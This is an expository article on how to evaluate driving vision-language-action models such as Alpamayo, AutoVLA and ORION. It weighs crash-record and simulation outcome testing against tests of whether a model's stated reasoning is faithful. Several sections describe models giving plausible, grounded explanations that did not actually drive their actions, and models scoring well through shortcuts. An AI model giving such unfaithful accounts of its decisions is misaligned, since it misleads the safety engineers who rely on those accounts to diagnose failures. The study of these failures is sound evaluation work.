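# Process and outcome evaluation of safety-critical vision-language models

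## Driving models that state their reasons, and two ways to test them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM so that it also outputs an action. For a car, the action is a trajectory, a planned path given as a series of future positions. Before they output the trajectory, many driving VLAs generate one sentence to several paragraphs of text about the scene and the decision. This text is the model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought.

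Engineers want the stated reasoning because a list of future positions explains very little after something has gone wrong. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of driving VLAs called Alpamayo, and its *LLM Info* (2026) recommends that safety engineers use the models' stated reasoning to diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action generation. That use assumes that the reasoning is connected to how the model produced the path. Researchers disagree over whether it is, and over whether anyone needs to know, since engineers can test how the car drives.

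### One scene, from camera to path

Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, towards a crosswalk, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card of a VLA with about ten billion parameters, lists what the model receives at this moment. Four cameras (a wide and a telephoto view ahead, and one across to each side) supply four frames each, covering the last 0.4 seconds. The software shrinks every frame from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 320 by 576. The model also receives the car's last 16 positions and orientations, a tenth of a second apart, and optionally a navigation instruction such as a left turn. The past positions matter because they reveal the car's speed and whether it has already begun to brake.

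The model converts all of this into tokens, the units a language model processes. A token may represent part of a word or a patch of an image. In NVIDIA's paper on the previous version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, one for each 28-by-28-pixel square. A distant pedestrian may fill only one or two of these squares.

Then the model generates its reason token by token, with each token depending on everything before it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, give a typical sentence: "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". They point out that a reader infers both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a real cause of the slowing.

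The trajectory comes last. In Alpamayo 1.5, it consists of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. Internally, the model represents the path as an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, and simple equations of motion turn these into positions, so a car can physically follow the path. If the acceleration is a steady −2 metres per second squared, the speed falls by 0.2 metres per second at every step and the car stops after five seconds and 25 metres. If the car instead held its speed despite the pedestrian, the last point would be 64 metres ahead.

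Models learn to write such sentences by imitating training examples. For AutoVLA, a driving VLA from the University of California, Los Angeles (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, *AutoVLA*, 2025), a much larger VLM wrote the example explanations, with the human driver's actual action as a hint. People checked 3,000 of these explanations and accepted 88.8 percent. NVIDIA's annotators follow a stricter procedure. They list the relevant objects from two seconds of video, watch the next six seconds to see what the driver decided, and write a sentence that may cite only objects from that list. NVIDIA calls the result a chain of causation. A VLM labels most of the clips by a similar procedure. In both cases, the annotator explains someone else's decision while already knowing what it was. Imitating these explanations teaches a model what a good explanation looks like, but does not guarantee that the model's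 own path depends on the explanation it gives.

### How the text reaches the path

All the models here are transformers, and the link between text and path runs through the mechanism called attention. At each step a transformer has to combine information from the tokens it has already processed. It computes a vector called a query for the current position, and compares it with a vector called a key that belongs to each available token. The better the match, the larger the share that token receives. With *q* for the query, *k* for a key and *d* for the length of the vectors, the share of token *j* is

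weight(*j*) = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*).

These shares are the attention weights, and they add up to one. The transformer then takes a third vector from each token, its value, and uses the weights to compute a weighted average of the values. For example, while the model is generating the word "slow", a patch showing the pedestrian might get a weight of 0.3 and a patch of sky 0.01. A model does this many times in parallel in every layer, so there is no single set of weights for a decision. Researchers often lay the weights over the image as a heat map, but they disagree about how much the map shows about what the model used.

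AutoVLA has the most direct connection between text and action. Its input is four frames from each of three cameras, taken half a second apart, together with the car's speed, acceleration and past actions. Zhou and colleagues clustered recorded vehicle motion to produce 2,048 action tokens, which they added to the vocabulary of an ordinary VLM. Each token represents half a second of movement, defined by the distance forward, the distance sideways and the change of heading. The model generates its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with ten action tokens that make a five-second path. The reasoning, including the sentence about the pedestrian, is part of the context when the model picks each action token, just as earlier words are when it picks a later word.

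AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning. In this mode, which Zhou and colleagues call fast thinking, the model outputs a short fixed phrase instead of an explanation, followed immediately by the action tokens. They measured an average of about 1.1 seconds per plan in this mode and 10.5 seconds with full reasoning. A car at 36 km/h travels 105 metres in 10.5 seconds. They later used reinforcement learning, with a penalty on long reasoning, to confine full reasoning to harder scenes.

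Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 split the work between two networks. A VLM processes the images and motion history and generates a sentence stating the reason for the maneuver. A smaller transformer, the action expert, then produces the path. It attends to the VLM's KV-cache, which holds the keys and values computed for every token, rather than reading the sentence as text. The action expert starts from random accelerations and curvatures and refines them into a plausible path, using five or ten steps in NVIDIA's settings. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 for a 40-token sentence and fewer than 9 for the path. Because the cache also covers the image patches and motion history, information about a pedestrian can reach the action expert through both the images and the sentence.

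The two Alpamayo versions share this design but differ in training, so they are useful to compare. Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer VLM and went through reinforcement learning after supervised training. The Alpamayo-R1 paper also describes reinforcement learning, but according to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model they tested had only supervised training. NVIDIA has since renamed R1 to Alpamayo 1, but most research papers keep the old name.

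The connection from text to path is much narrower in *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi. ORION first condenses the camera images into a few hundred scene tokens, plus a small memory of earlier frames. A language model then answers a fixed series of questions in which it describes the scene, reviews the recent past, analyses the important objects and reasons about the action. Finally, it produces a special planning token, whose vector a separate planner turns into a trajectory. The answers about the pedestrian can affect the trajectory only through this vector, which the scene tokens also influence.

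Manalu and colleagues write the general case in two lines. Let *x* be everything the model receives (images, motion history, instructions), *c* the stated reasoning and *a* the trajectory. Then

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), and *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*).

The model generates its reasoning from the input, then the trajectory from both. Most of the difficulty comes from the *x* in the second expression. Because the path generator still has the images and the motion history, it can produce a sensible path while making little or no use of *c*. None of the three designs rules this out, but they differ in how much the text can influence the path.

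The connection between the reasoning and the path also determines which tests are possible. With AutoVLA, an experimenter can change the sentence and let the model continue from the altered text. With the Alpamayo models, the experimenter has to run the VLM over the new sentence so that it refills the store. With ORION, the experimenter can substitute the answers and see what is preserved when they are compressed into the planning token, though a change in wording might affect that token as much as a change in meaning. In some systems, the reasoning has no effect on the path to test. Manalu and colleagues left out a model called OmniDrive because its planning component does not take the reasoning as input, so the text cannot influence the path even if it is accurate.

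### Outcome evaluation and process evaluation

Outcome evaluation scores what a system outputs or causes, such as answers, trajectories and collisions. Process evaluation scores how the system produced that output, including the evidence it used, the reasoning it stated and its attention. In the crosswalk scene, an outcome test checks whether the car stopped, and a process test checks whether the pedestrian was the reason.

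The terms "process" and "outcome" come from work on training language models to solve mathematics problems. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on the final answer alone with feedback on every step of a solution. The two methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting the steps right required step-by-step feedback or a learned imitation of it. A year later researchers at OpenAI found that, on harder problems, a checking model trained on step-by-step feedback was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

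Driving research has well-established outcome measures. The commonest is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. For trajectories with *T* points *p*ₜ and *r*ₜ,

ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ − *r*ₜ‖.

Final displacement error (FDE) measures only the distance between the last points of two trajectories, usually the model's plan and the path a human driver took. minADE₆, a variant of average displacement error, lets the model propose six trajectories and counts only the one closest to the human's, so a model can score well even if its other five proposals are bad.

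ADE measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's trajectory, so a safer plan can get a worse score. Suppose the human driver stopped after 25 metres, one metre before the crosswalk. A plan that brakes a little more gently and stops after 27 metres leaves the front of the car in the crosswalk. A plan that brakes harder and stops after 21 metres is safe but gets a worse ADE. Manalu and colleagues use the same formula to compare two trajectories from one model, before and after a change to its input. ADE then measures how far the change moved the plan, and a large value is neither good nor bad in itself.

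An open-loop test compares a plan with a recorded drive, without using the plan to move a car. In a closed-loop test, a simulated or real vehicle follows the plan for a moment, the cameras provide a new view from wherever the vehicle has ended up, and the model plans again. Small errors can then add up, or the model can correct them. *Alpamayo-R1* calls it well established that strong open-loop results do not necessarily carry over to closed-loop driving, so NVIDIA also tested the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions and renders the view from new positions. There, NVIDIA measured how often the car left the drivable area and how often it came too close to another road user.

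Closed-loop tests also have gaps. In those AlpaSim runs, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a simulated pedestrian will not jump back from a car that fails to brake. NVIDIA picked the 75 scenarios, each 20 seconds long, for their difficulty. The ORION and AutoVLA teams instead used Bench2Drive, which has 44 types of interactive scenario in the CARLA simulator. NVIDIA also put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle and reports that it handled city traffic without human intervention, but the paper does not give the number of kilometres or incidents.

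All of these measures could give the same results even if the stated reasoning were nonsense. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a test framework from Uber, criticize existing driving benchmarks on these grounds, because they score the trajectory without testing whether the text is relevant to it. Scoring the text separately does not solve the problem. Manalu and colleagues observe that a model may score well on both text and trajectory while the trajectory follows from a shortcut that the text never mentions.

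### What can be right or wrong about a stated reason

"The reasoning was good" can mean at least four things, and arguments in this field often go astray by sliding from one to another.

A statement or decision is grounded if it is based on what is in the image. If a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian when the crosswalk is empty, the statement is ungrounded, even if slowing down is prudent. Evaluators can test grounding by editing a pedestrian out of the camera frames and checking whether the model's stated reason changes.

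Reasoning is plausible if it sounds right to a person. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example in which two pedestrians were about to clear the car's path. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote that it was waiting at the intersection and yielding to pedestrians. Most readers would accept this explanation, but it left out the important fact that the car could soon move off.

Consistency is agreement between the manoeuvre a model states and the trajectory it outputs. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a failure at a stop sign in which the text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but in the planned trajectory the car stopped partway and never resumed. Consistency is the easiest of the four properties to check automatically. NVIDIA's software translates the trajectory into elementary actions such as braking or steering left, extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and checks whether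 the two match.

Faithfulness is the hardest to establish. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. In the crosswalk example, suppose the past positions show the car already slowing because it was braking before the pedestrian appeared. The model has learned that slowing cars usually keep slowing, so it plans to brake, but its stated reason is the pedestrian. That reason is grounded, because there is a pedestrian, and it sounds right and agrees with the path. It is still unfaithful, and if a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car that was not yet slowing, the model might not brake.

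Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in a 2020 paper on language models that both driving studies cite. An explanation can convince a reader without describing the computation behind the output, so a reader's approval is not evidence of faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the paper that a claim of faithfulness needs an intervention, a test that changes one thing and observes what else changes. For a driving model, that could mean replacing the sentence about the pedestrian with one about a clear road, keeping the same images, and seeing whether the path changes. Agreement between the text and the path is not enough, since both may follow separately from the images.

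### Reasoning models in real vehicles

Alpamayo's published models do not drive customers' cars. As of August 2026, NVIDIA described them as teacher models that run in data centres, which a carmaker can use to train a smaller student model for the vehicle. It expected the first production cars with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. The models had been downloaded more than 600,000 times by then, but NVIDIA warns against treating downloads as deployment. In November it released Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is meant to run on the car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this model has a two-billion-parameter language backbone, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory on NVIDIA's in-car hardware, and generates reasoning only when needed.

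One-stage end-to-end systems and VLAs in the broader sense went into cars in China in large numbers during 2025 and 2026, according to DoNews' *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026), a Chinese trade column. At the end of November, Sia (2026) reported in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the carmaker XPENG had developed a way to run its second-generation VLA on the Orin-X, an older in-car chip. But a VLA need not write anything out, so a car that runs one does not necessarily produce reasons that someone could inspect.

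Both trends complicate process evaluation. A student model is a different network from its teacher, so even if the teacher's reasoning has been found faithful, the student's would have to be tested separately. A model that reasons only when needed produces no text to examine during long stretches of ordinary driving. Evaluators then also have to judge whether it was right to skip the reasoning at a given moment, and the driving record is the obvious place to check.

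### Three positions

Some hold that safety depends on what the car does, so trust should rest on enough well-chosen driving tests, whatever reasons the model states. Others hold that no set of tests covers every road and that evaluators must also inspect the process, because a model that brakes for the wrong reason will eventually encounter a pedestrian when that reason is absent. Sceptics of process measures reply that stated reasoning and attention maps can look like an account of the decision without being one, and may make people overconfident in the system.

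## The case for judging a system by how it drives

Safety is the absence of harm, so the most direct test of a driving system's safety is to count the harm it causes. A pedestrian hit by a car is no better off if the car had a sound reason for its plan. On this view, stated reasoning matters only as far as it helps to predict collisions, and an evaluator can count collisions without any theory of how a neural network reaches a decision. Evaluators can also use the same count to compare a VLA, a conventional robotaxi and a human driver.

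Society already judges human drivers largely by how they drive. An examiner watches a learner drive, and afterwards the courts and insurers go by the driver's record, but nobody inspects the learner's thoughts. Licensing authorities often set a knowledge test too, though a learner who passes it still has to show that they can drive. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces a knowledge test for language models, with questions on traffic rules, signs and right of way.

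Advocates of outcome testing also point out that a fluent explanation cannot improve a driving record, which matters for models that learned to explain themselves by imitating good explanations. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) showed how much the quality of a model's explanations can differ from the quality of its driving. The researchers connected four general-purpose models, which had probably had no driving-specific training, to a 2022 Toyota Corolla and asked each to drive a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. A model could request camera frames, command a steering percentage, speed and duration, or stop the car. While the model was thinking, the car kept moving until the current command ran out. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and after a failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what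 had gone wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 9 to 45 percent over three attempts. Grok 4.6 never passed 11 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended all three attempts at 6 percent, although both models diagnosed their mistakes accurately. Sol had used the colour of the cones to work out which side of the lane they marked. Before its third attempt, it correctly stated that colour was irrelevant and that the line of cones was the lane's left boundary. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the first bend again, so a grade based on its diagnosis would have overstated how well it could drive.

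Each model had only one independent trial, and the score depended on the researchers' choice to count progress only while the car was within four metres of the centre line. With a limit of three metres, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17 percent instead of 49.

### The crash record of driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares all their crashes, regardless of fault, with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

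| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance could have changed such a small count substantially. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. For a count of three, the 95 percent interval is 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent if the benchmark is exact. For injury crashes of any severity, about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 percent, so chance cannot explain either difference.

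The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference from human drivers is not statistically significant.

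The fairness of the human benchmark is a bigger question than luck. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. People do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. It also reflects driving as it is now, including drunk and tired drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober and attentive driver would set.

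The methods have been peer reviewed, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which applied them to 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has also done an independent analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 percent below for injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

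It is less clear how far this record applies to VLMs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two main parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. The other is a "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, which interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera images. A diagram by Tsui in *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both parts feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions. So the current system uses a VLM to drive, but in August 2026 Waymo still assigned instantaneous control to the sensor-fusion part and slower deliberation to the VLM (Waymo, 2026). These descriptions do not show how often the VLM changes what the car does.

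Many of the earlier miles may not have involved a VLM. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had researched how to incorporate models like Gemini into its technology. By the end of that year, the cars had already completed more than 170 million of the 271.3 million miles. Passengers can talk to a separate Gemini assistant, but it cannot control the car's movement or route (Gangwar, 2026). The crash record is strong evidence that people can judge a driverless system by counting outcomes, but weak evidence about models like Alpamayo, which plan from camera images and a stated reason.

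### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much harder to count than injuries because they are rare. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

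(1 − *F*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*Fn*).

An evaluator who has seen *n* miles without a failure wants the highest value of *F* that is still believable. The usual convention is to rule out any *F* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05 gives *Fn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is

*F* ≈ 3/*n*.

This bound falls to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when *n* is about 275 million. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, but would have a 5 percent chance of causing none.

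That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fatality rate similar to the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need more than 11 billion miles.

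In 2016, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months but would still need more than 50 years for 11 billion. Injury rates are now easy to measure, because Kalra and Paddock's minimum distance for showing that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries is 3.9 million miles, which Waymo's cars cover in about a week.

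Waymo's total is now almost exactly 275 million miles, but this does not establish how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes that no deaths occur and that the system never changes, and its benchmark covers all types of roads and motor vehicles in the country. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

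### A new release or a new city

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every mile tests the same car on the same kind of road. Developers often change their software, and strictly speaking the mile count restarts with each change.

If Waymo's fleet drives 16 million miles with a release over four weeks and nobody dies, the upper bound on the release's death rate is about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. The same miles provide much more evidence about injuries. The fleet would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's past rate and about 60 at the human rate, so it would be noticeable within weeks if a release drove only as well as an average person.

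If one such release had driven 16 million of the 271.3 million miles, it would not stand out in the total. Waymo's overall injury rate would have been 0.85 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 77 percent below the human benchmark. Waymo defends pooling its releases by arguing that splitting the data reduces statistical power and that researchers have long studied automatic emergency braking by grouping several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it doesn't show whether next month's software is safe enough to approve. Waymo says it makes that decision using separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

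A new city raises a similar problem. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crashes. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so even zero crashes is not yet enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers there. In Austin, 21 million miles without a serious-injury crash give a bound of 0.14, just below the benchmark of 0.17. Evaluators can supplement the Atlanta data with evidence from Phoenix, but only by assuming that whatever makes the cars safe in Phoenix is also present in Atlanta.

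Some faults do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. The company issued a software recall in December 2025, and its filing reported no collisions. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo had finished installing the new software. The fleet was also driving far more by then, so the count alone does not prove that the fix had no effect. A separate recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis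 recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Outcome testing can catch such faults only if someone decides to count illegal and dangerous manoeuvres as well as crashes.

### Simulated driving

Simulation lets developers test a release before it reaches the road and focus on the most important situations. Waymo (2026) reports that its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Its latest simulator can start from a real event and generate camera and lidar data for a different continuation, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

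Simulation is attractive because it can skip the miles in which nothing happens. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 10,000 miles, and that a fatal failure can happen only then. Showing that such failures happen less than once per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles of ordinary driving without one. Those miles would contain 30,000 encounters, which a simulator can run without the driving in between. The results carry over to the road if the simulated pedestrians look and behave like real ones, in the same mix, and if the developer has thought of every kind of encounter that matters. Simulating more miles does not help to meet either condition.

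Academic researchers mostly use public benchmarks. Bench2Drive, which the ORION and AutoVLA teams used, consists of 220 short routes. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for a collision and 0.8 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route with one collision therefore still gets 60 out of 100. The best system on the Bench2Drive leaderboard in mid-2026 averaged 89. These scores are useful for ranking systems, but nobody can convert them into deaths per mile.

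Open-loop scores are even further from measuring road safety, because the system's errors can't build up during the test. *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that open-loop scores often overestimate how well a model drives. A good open-loop score is therefore a poor basis for trust, though this finding does not establish how strongly open-loop and closed-loop scores are related.

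Jia and colleagues built a test that scores a VLM's answers and its driving in the same closed-loop run. At intervals, the simulator passes the exact state of the scene to an expert program, which works out the right answers to questions such as whether the car needs to brake. The VLM answers the same questions from camera images or a top-down map. Its last answer, a choice of direction and speed, controls the car. The expert program can answer the questions wherever the car ends up, even off the road, so they cover situations that recorded human drives rarely contain.

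They tested three small VLMs with each kind of input, both with and without a chain of thought in which earlier answers informed later ones. For Qwen2.5-VL with camera images, the chain raised the score for the braking question from 57.7 to 62.9 and the score for describing the right action from 58.1 to 69.7, but the driving score fell from 58.9 to 42.2. This may be because the final command got worse, with its score falling from 51.0 to 46.5. Across all twelve runs, the published scores for the braking question correlate with the driving score at only 0.31, compared with 0.86 for the final command, so an evaluator can learn little about how these models drive by asking them whether to brake.

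Twelve runs of three weak models provide little evidence. None of the models completed more than 20 percent of its routes without a penalty. Jia and colleagues conclude that chain of thought made the driving worse, but it did so in only three of their six comparisons.

### Before there is a record

Advocates of process evaluation accept most of this arithmetic and base their main objection on it. A new system has no record, so someone has to decide whether to allow it on the road before there are any outcomes to count. Later, its record will mostly cover common situations and older software, while the deaths that evaluators most want to prevent will come from rare situations and new conditions.

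They also reject the comparison with a driving licence. A short road test is enough for a learner because the examiner can assume, for example, that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a grey coat. An examiner cannot assume this about a neural network, and some models score well on visual questions without using the image. If a model stops because of a cue that merely tends to accompany pedestrians, it can pass every test in which that cue is present.

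Defenders of outcome testing reply that this is a reason for better tests. If the worry is that a car brakes only when other cars are already braking, testers can run the crosswalk scene with no other cars. They can vary the coat, the light and the speed thousands of times and still count how often the car stops. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and designing regulations to change as evidence comes in.

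Staged release addresses failures that the test scenarios miss. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Starting small can reveal a dangerous system before it causes many deaths. In a pilot of one million miles, a system ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths on average. If its injury crashes were also ten times as frequent as those of human drivers, it would have nearly 40 injury crashes over that distance in cities like Waymo's, and the operator would stop the pilot long before the end.

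This protection depends on the dangerous faults also causing minor crashes. A system that drives smoothly for a million miles but fails to recognise a person lying in the road would pass the pilot and then kill someone after the fleet grew. A scenario test would find the fault at once if testers had thought to include a person lying in the road. Testers can't include every possible scene, and they choose better if they know which features of a scene the model relies on.

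## The case that good outputs can rest on the wrong evidence

Suppose two driving models are each tested on 500 crosswalk scenes, and in 495 of them another car is already braking for the pedestrian. One model detects pedestrians but misses one in a hundred. The other has learned to brake when nearby cars brake and does not respond to pedestrians at all. The first fails in about five scenes and the second fails in the five where no other car is braking, so both score about 99 percent. On streets with no other cars, the first model would still stop for 99 out of 100 pedestrians, while the second would stop for none.

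The copying model's success rate is the share of scenes that contain its cue. That share was 99 percent in the test, but it may be much lower in another city or at another hour. Researchers call relying on such a cue shortcut learning. A test score is an average over the scenes in the test, so it cannot show which rule the model used, and which rule it used matters most in conditions the test left out. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a shortcut that stops working fails in all of them at once.

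Advocates of process evaluation conclude that evaluators have to find out what evidence a model uses. A simple first step is to remove some of the evidence and see whether the answers get worse.

### Driving questions without the picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark built around this idea. The study asked 12 VLMs, including GPT-4o and two models specialised for driving, what nearby road users were doing, what they would do next and how the car should respond. It used 17 settings: the original images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and a completely black image. The benchmark has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs but far fewer distinct questions, because it repeats the same 1,261 questions for each kind of damage.

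On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o got 59.0 percent right with the image and 59.5 percent without it. Guessing among three options would give 33 percent, so the wording must have contained strong hints about the answers. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can use these to guess, for example, that a car in the middle of the front view is going straight ahead. People scored 93.3 percent with clear images and much lower with damaged ones, while most of the models' scores hardly changed.

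Some models did need the picture. Without it, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent, and Phi-3's fell from 54.5 to 17.5. The comparison is nearly useless for questions about the car's own behaviour, because the models scored only 23 to 36.5 percent on them with clear images. Guessing would give 25 percent, so they had very little accuracy to lose.

Open-ended questions were even easier to answer without the image. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers against a rubric, and GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 out of 100 when it had the image and 73.2 when it did not. Advice to be cautious and keep a safe distance suits almost any road, which may explain why the scores barely changed.

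Xie and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tests. In the dataset they started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 percent of questions about the car's own movement, so a model could do well by always choosing it. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. They also found that whether a model answered depended on how the question was worded. LLaVA-NeXT answered as if nothing were wrong with the image when the question didn't mention the snow or the failed camera. When the question did mention it, the model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on average, and its replies more often stated that the image did not allow an answer.

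### Similar accuracy, different habits

A model can also use the image and still be strongly biased toward one answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with two to eight billion parameters on 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question-and-answer pairs. Most questions concern a decision, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, and a program works out the right answer from existing labels for the weather, traffic lights and road users.

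They asked the questions with the image and with a blank image in its place. They also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, reworded the questions and negated them. The table gives the percentage results for bad weather.

| Model | Accuracy | When "yes" is right | When "no" is right | Negated questions | Answers changed by added weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 36.6 | 13.4 |
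| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 44.2 | 32.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 73.4 | 34.2 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy, but they would make very different mistakes in a car. PaliGemma is about equally reliable whichever answer is right. SmolVLM is heavily biased towards "no" and misses 56 percent of the questions whose right answer is "yes". The figures imply that "no" is right for about 55 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would score only 12 percentage points lower than either model.

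Negated questions show how little some models' answers depend on the exact wording. A model whose answers were unaffected by the word "not" would get the negated question wrong whenever it got the original right. On that assumption, Moondream would score about 40 percent on negated questions, and it scored 36.6 percent. LLaVA-OneVision would score about 22 percent but scored 44.2 percent, so the negation affected its answers, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-VL did almost as well on negated questions as on the originals, but it scored only 56.8 percent on a separate set about intersections.

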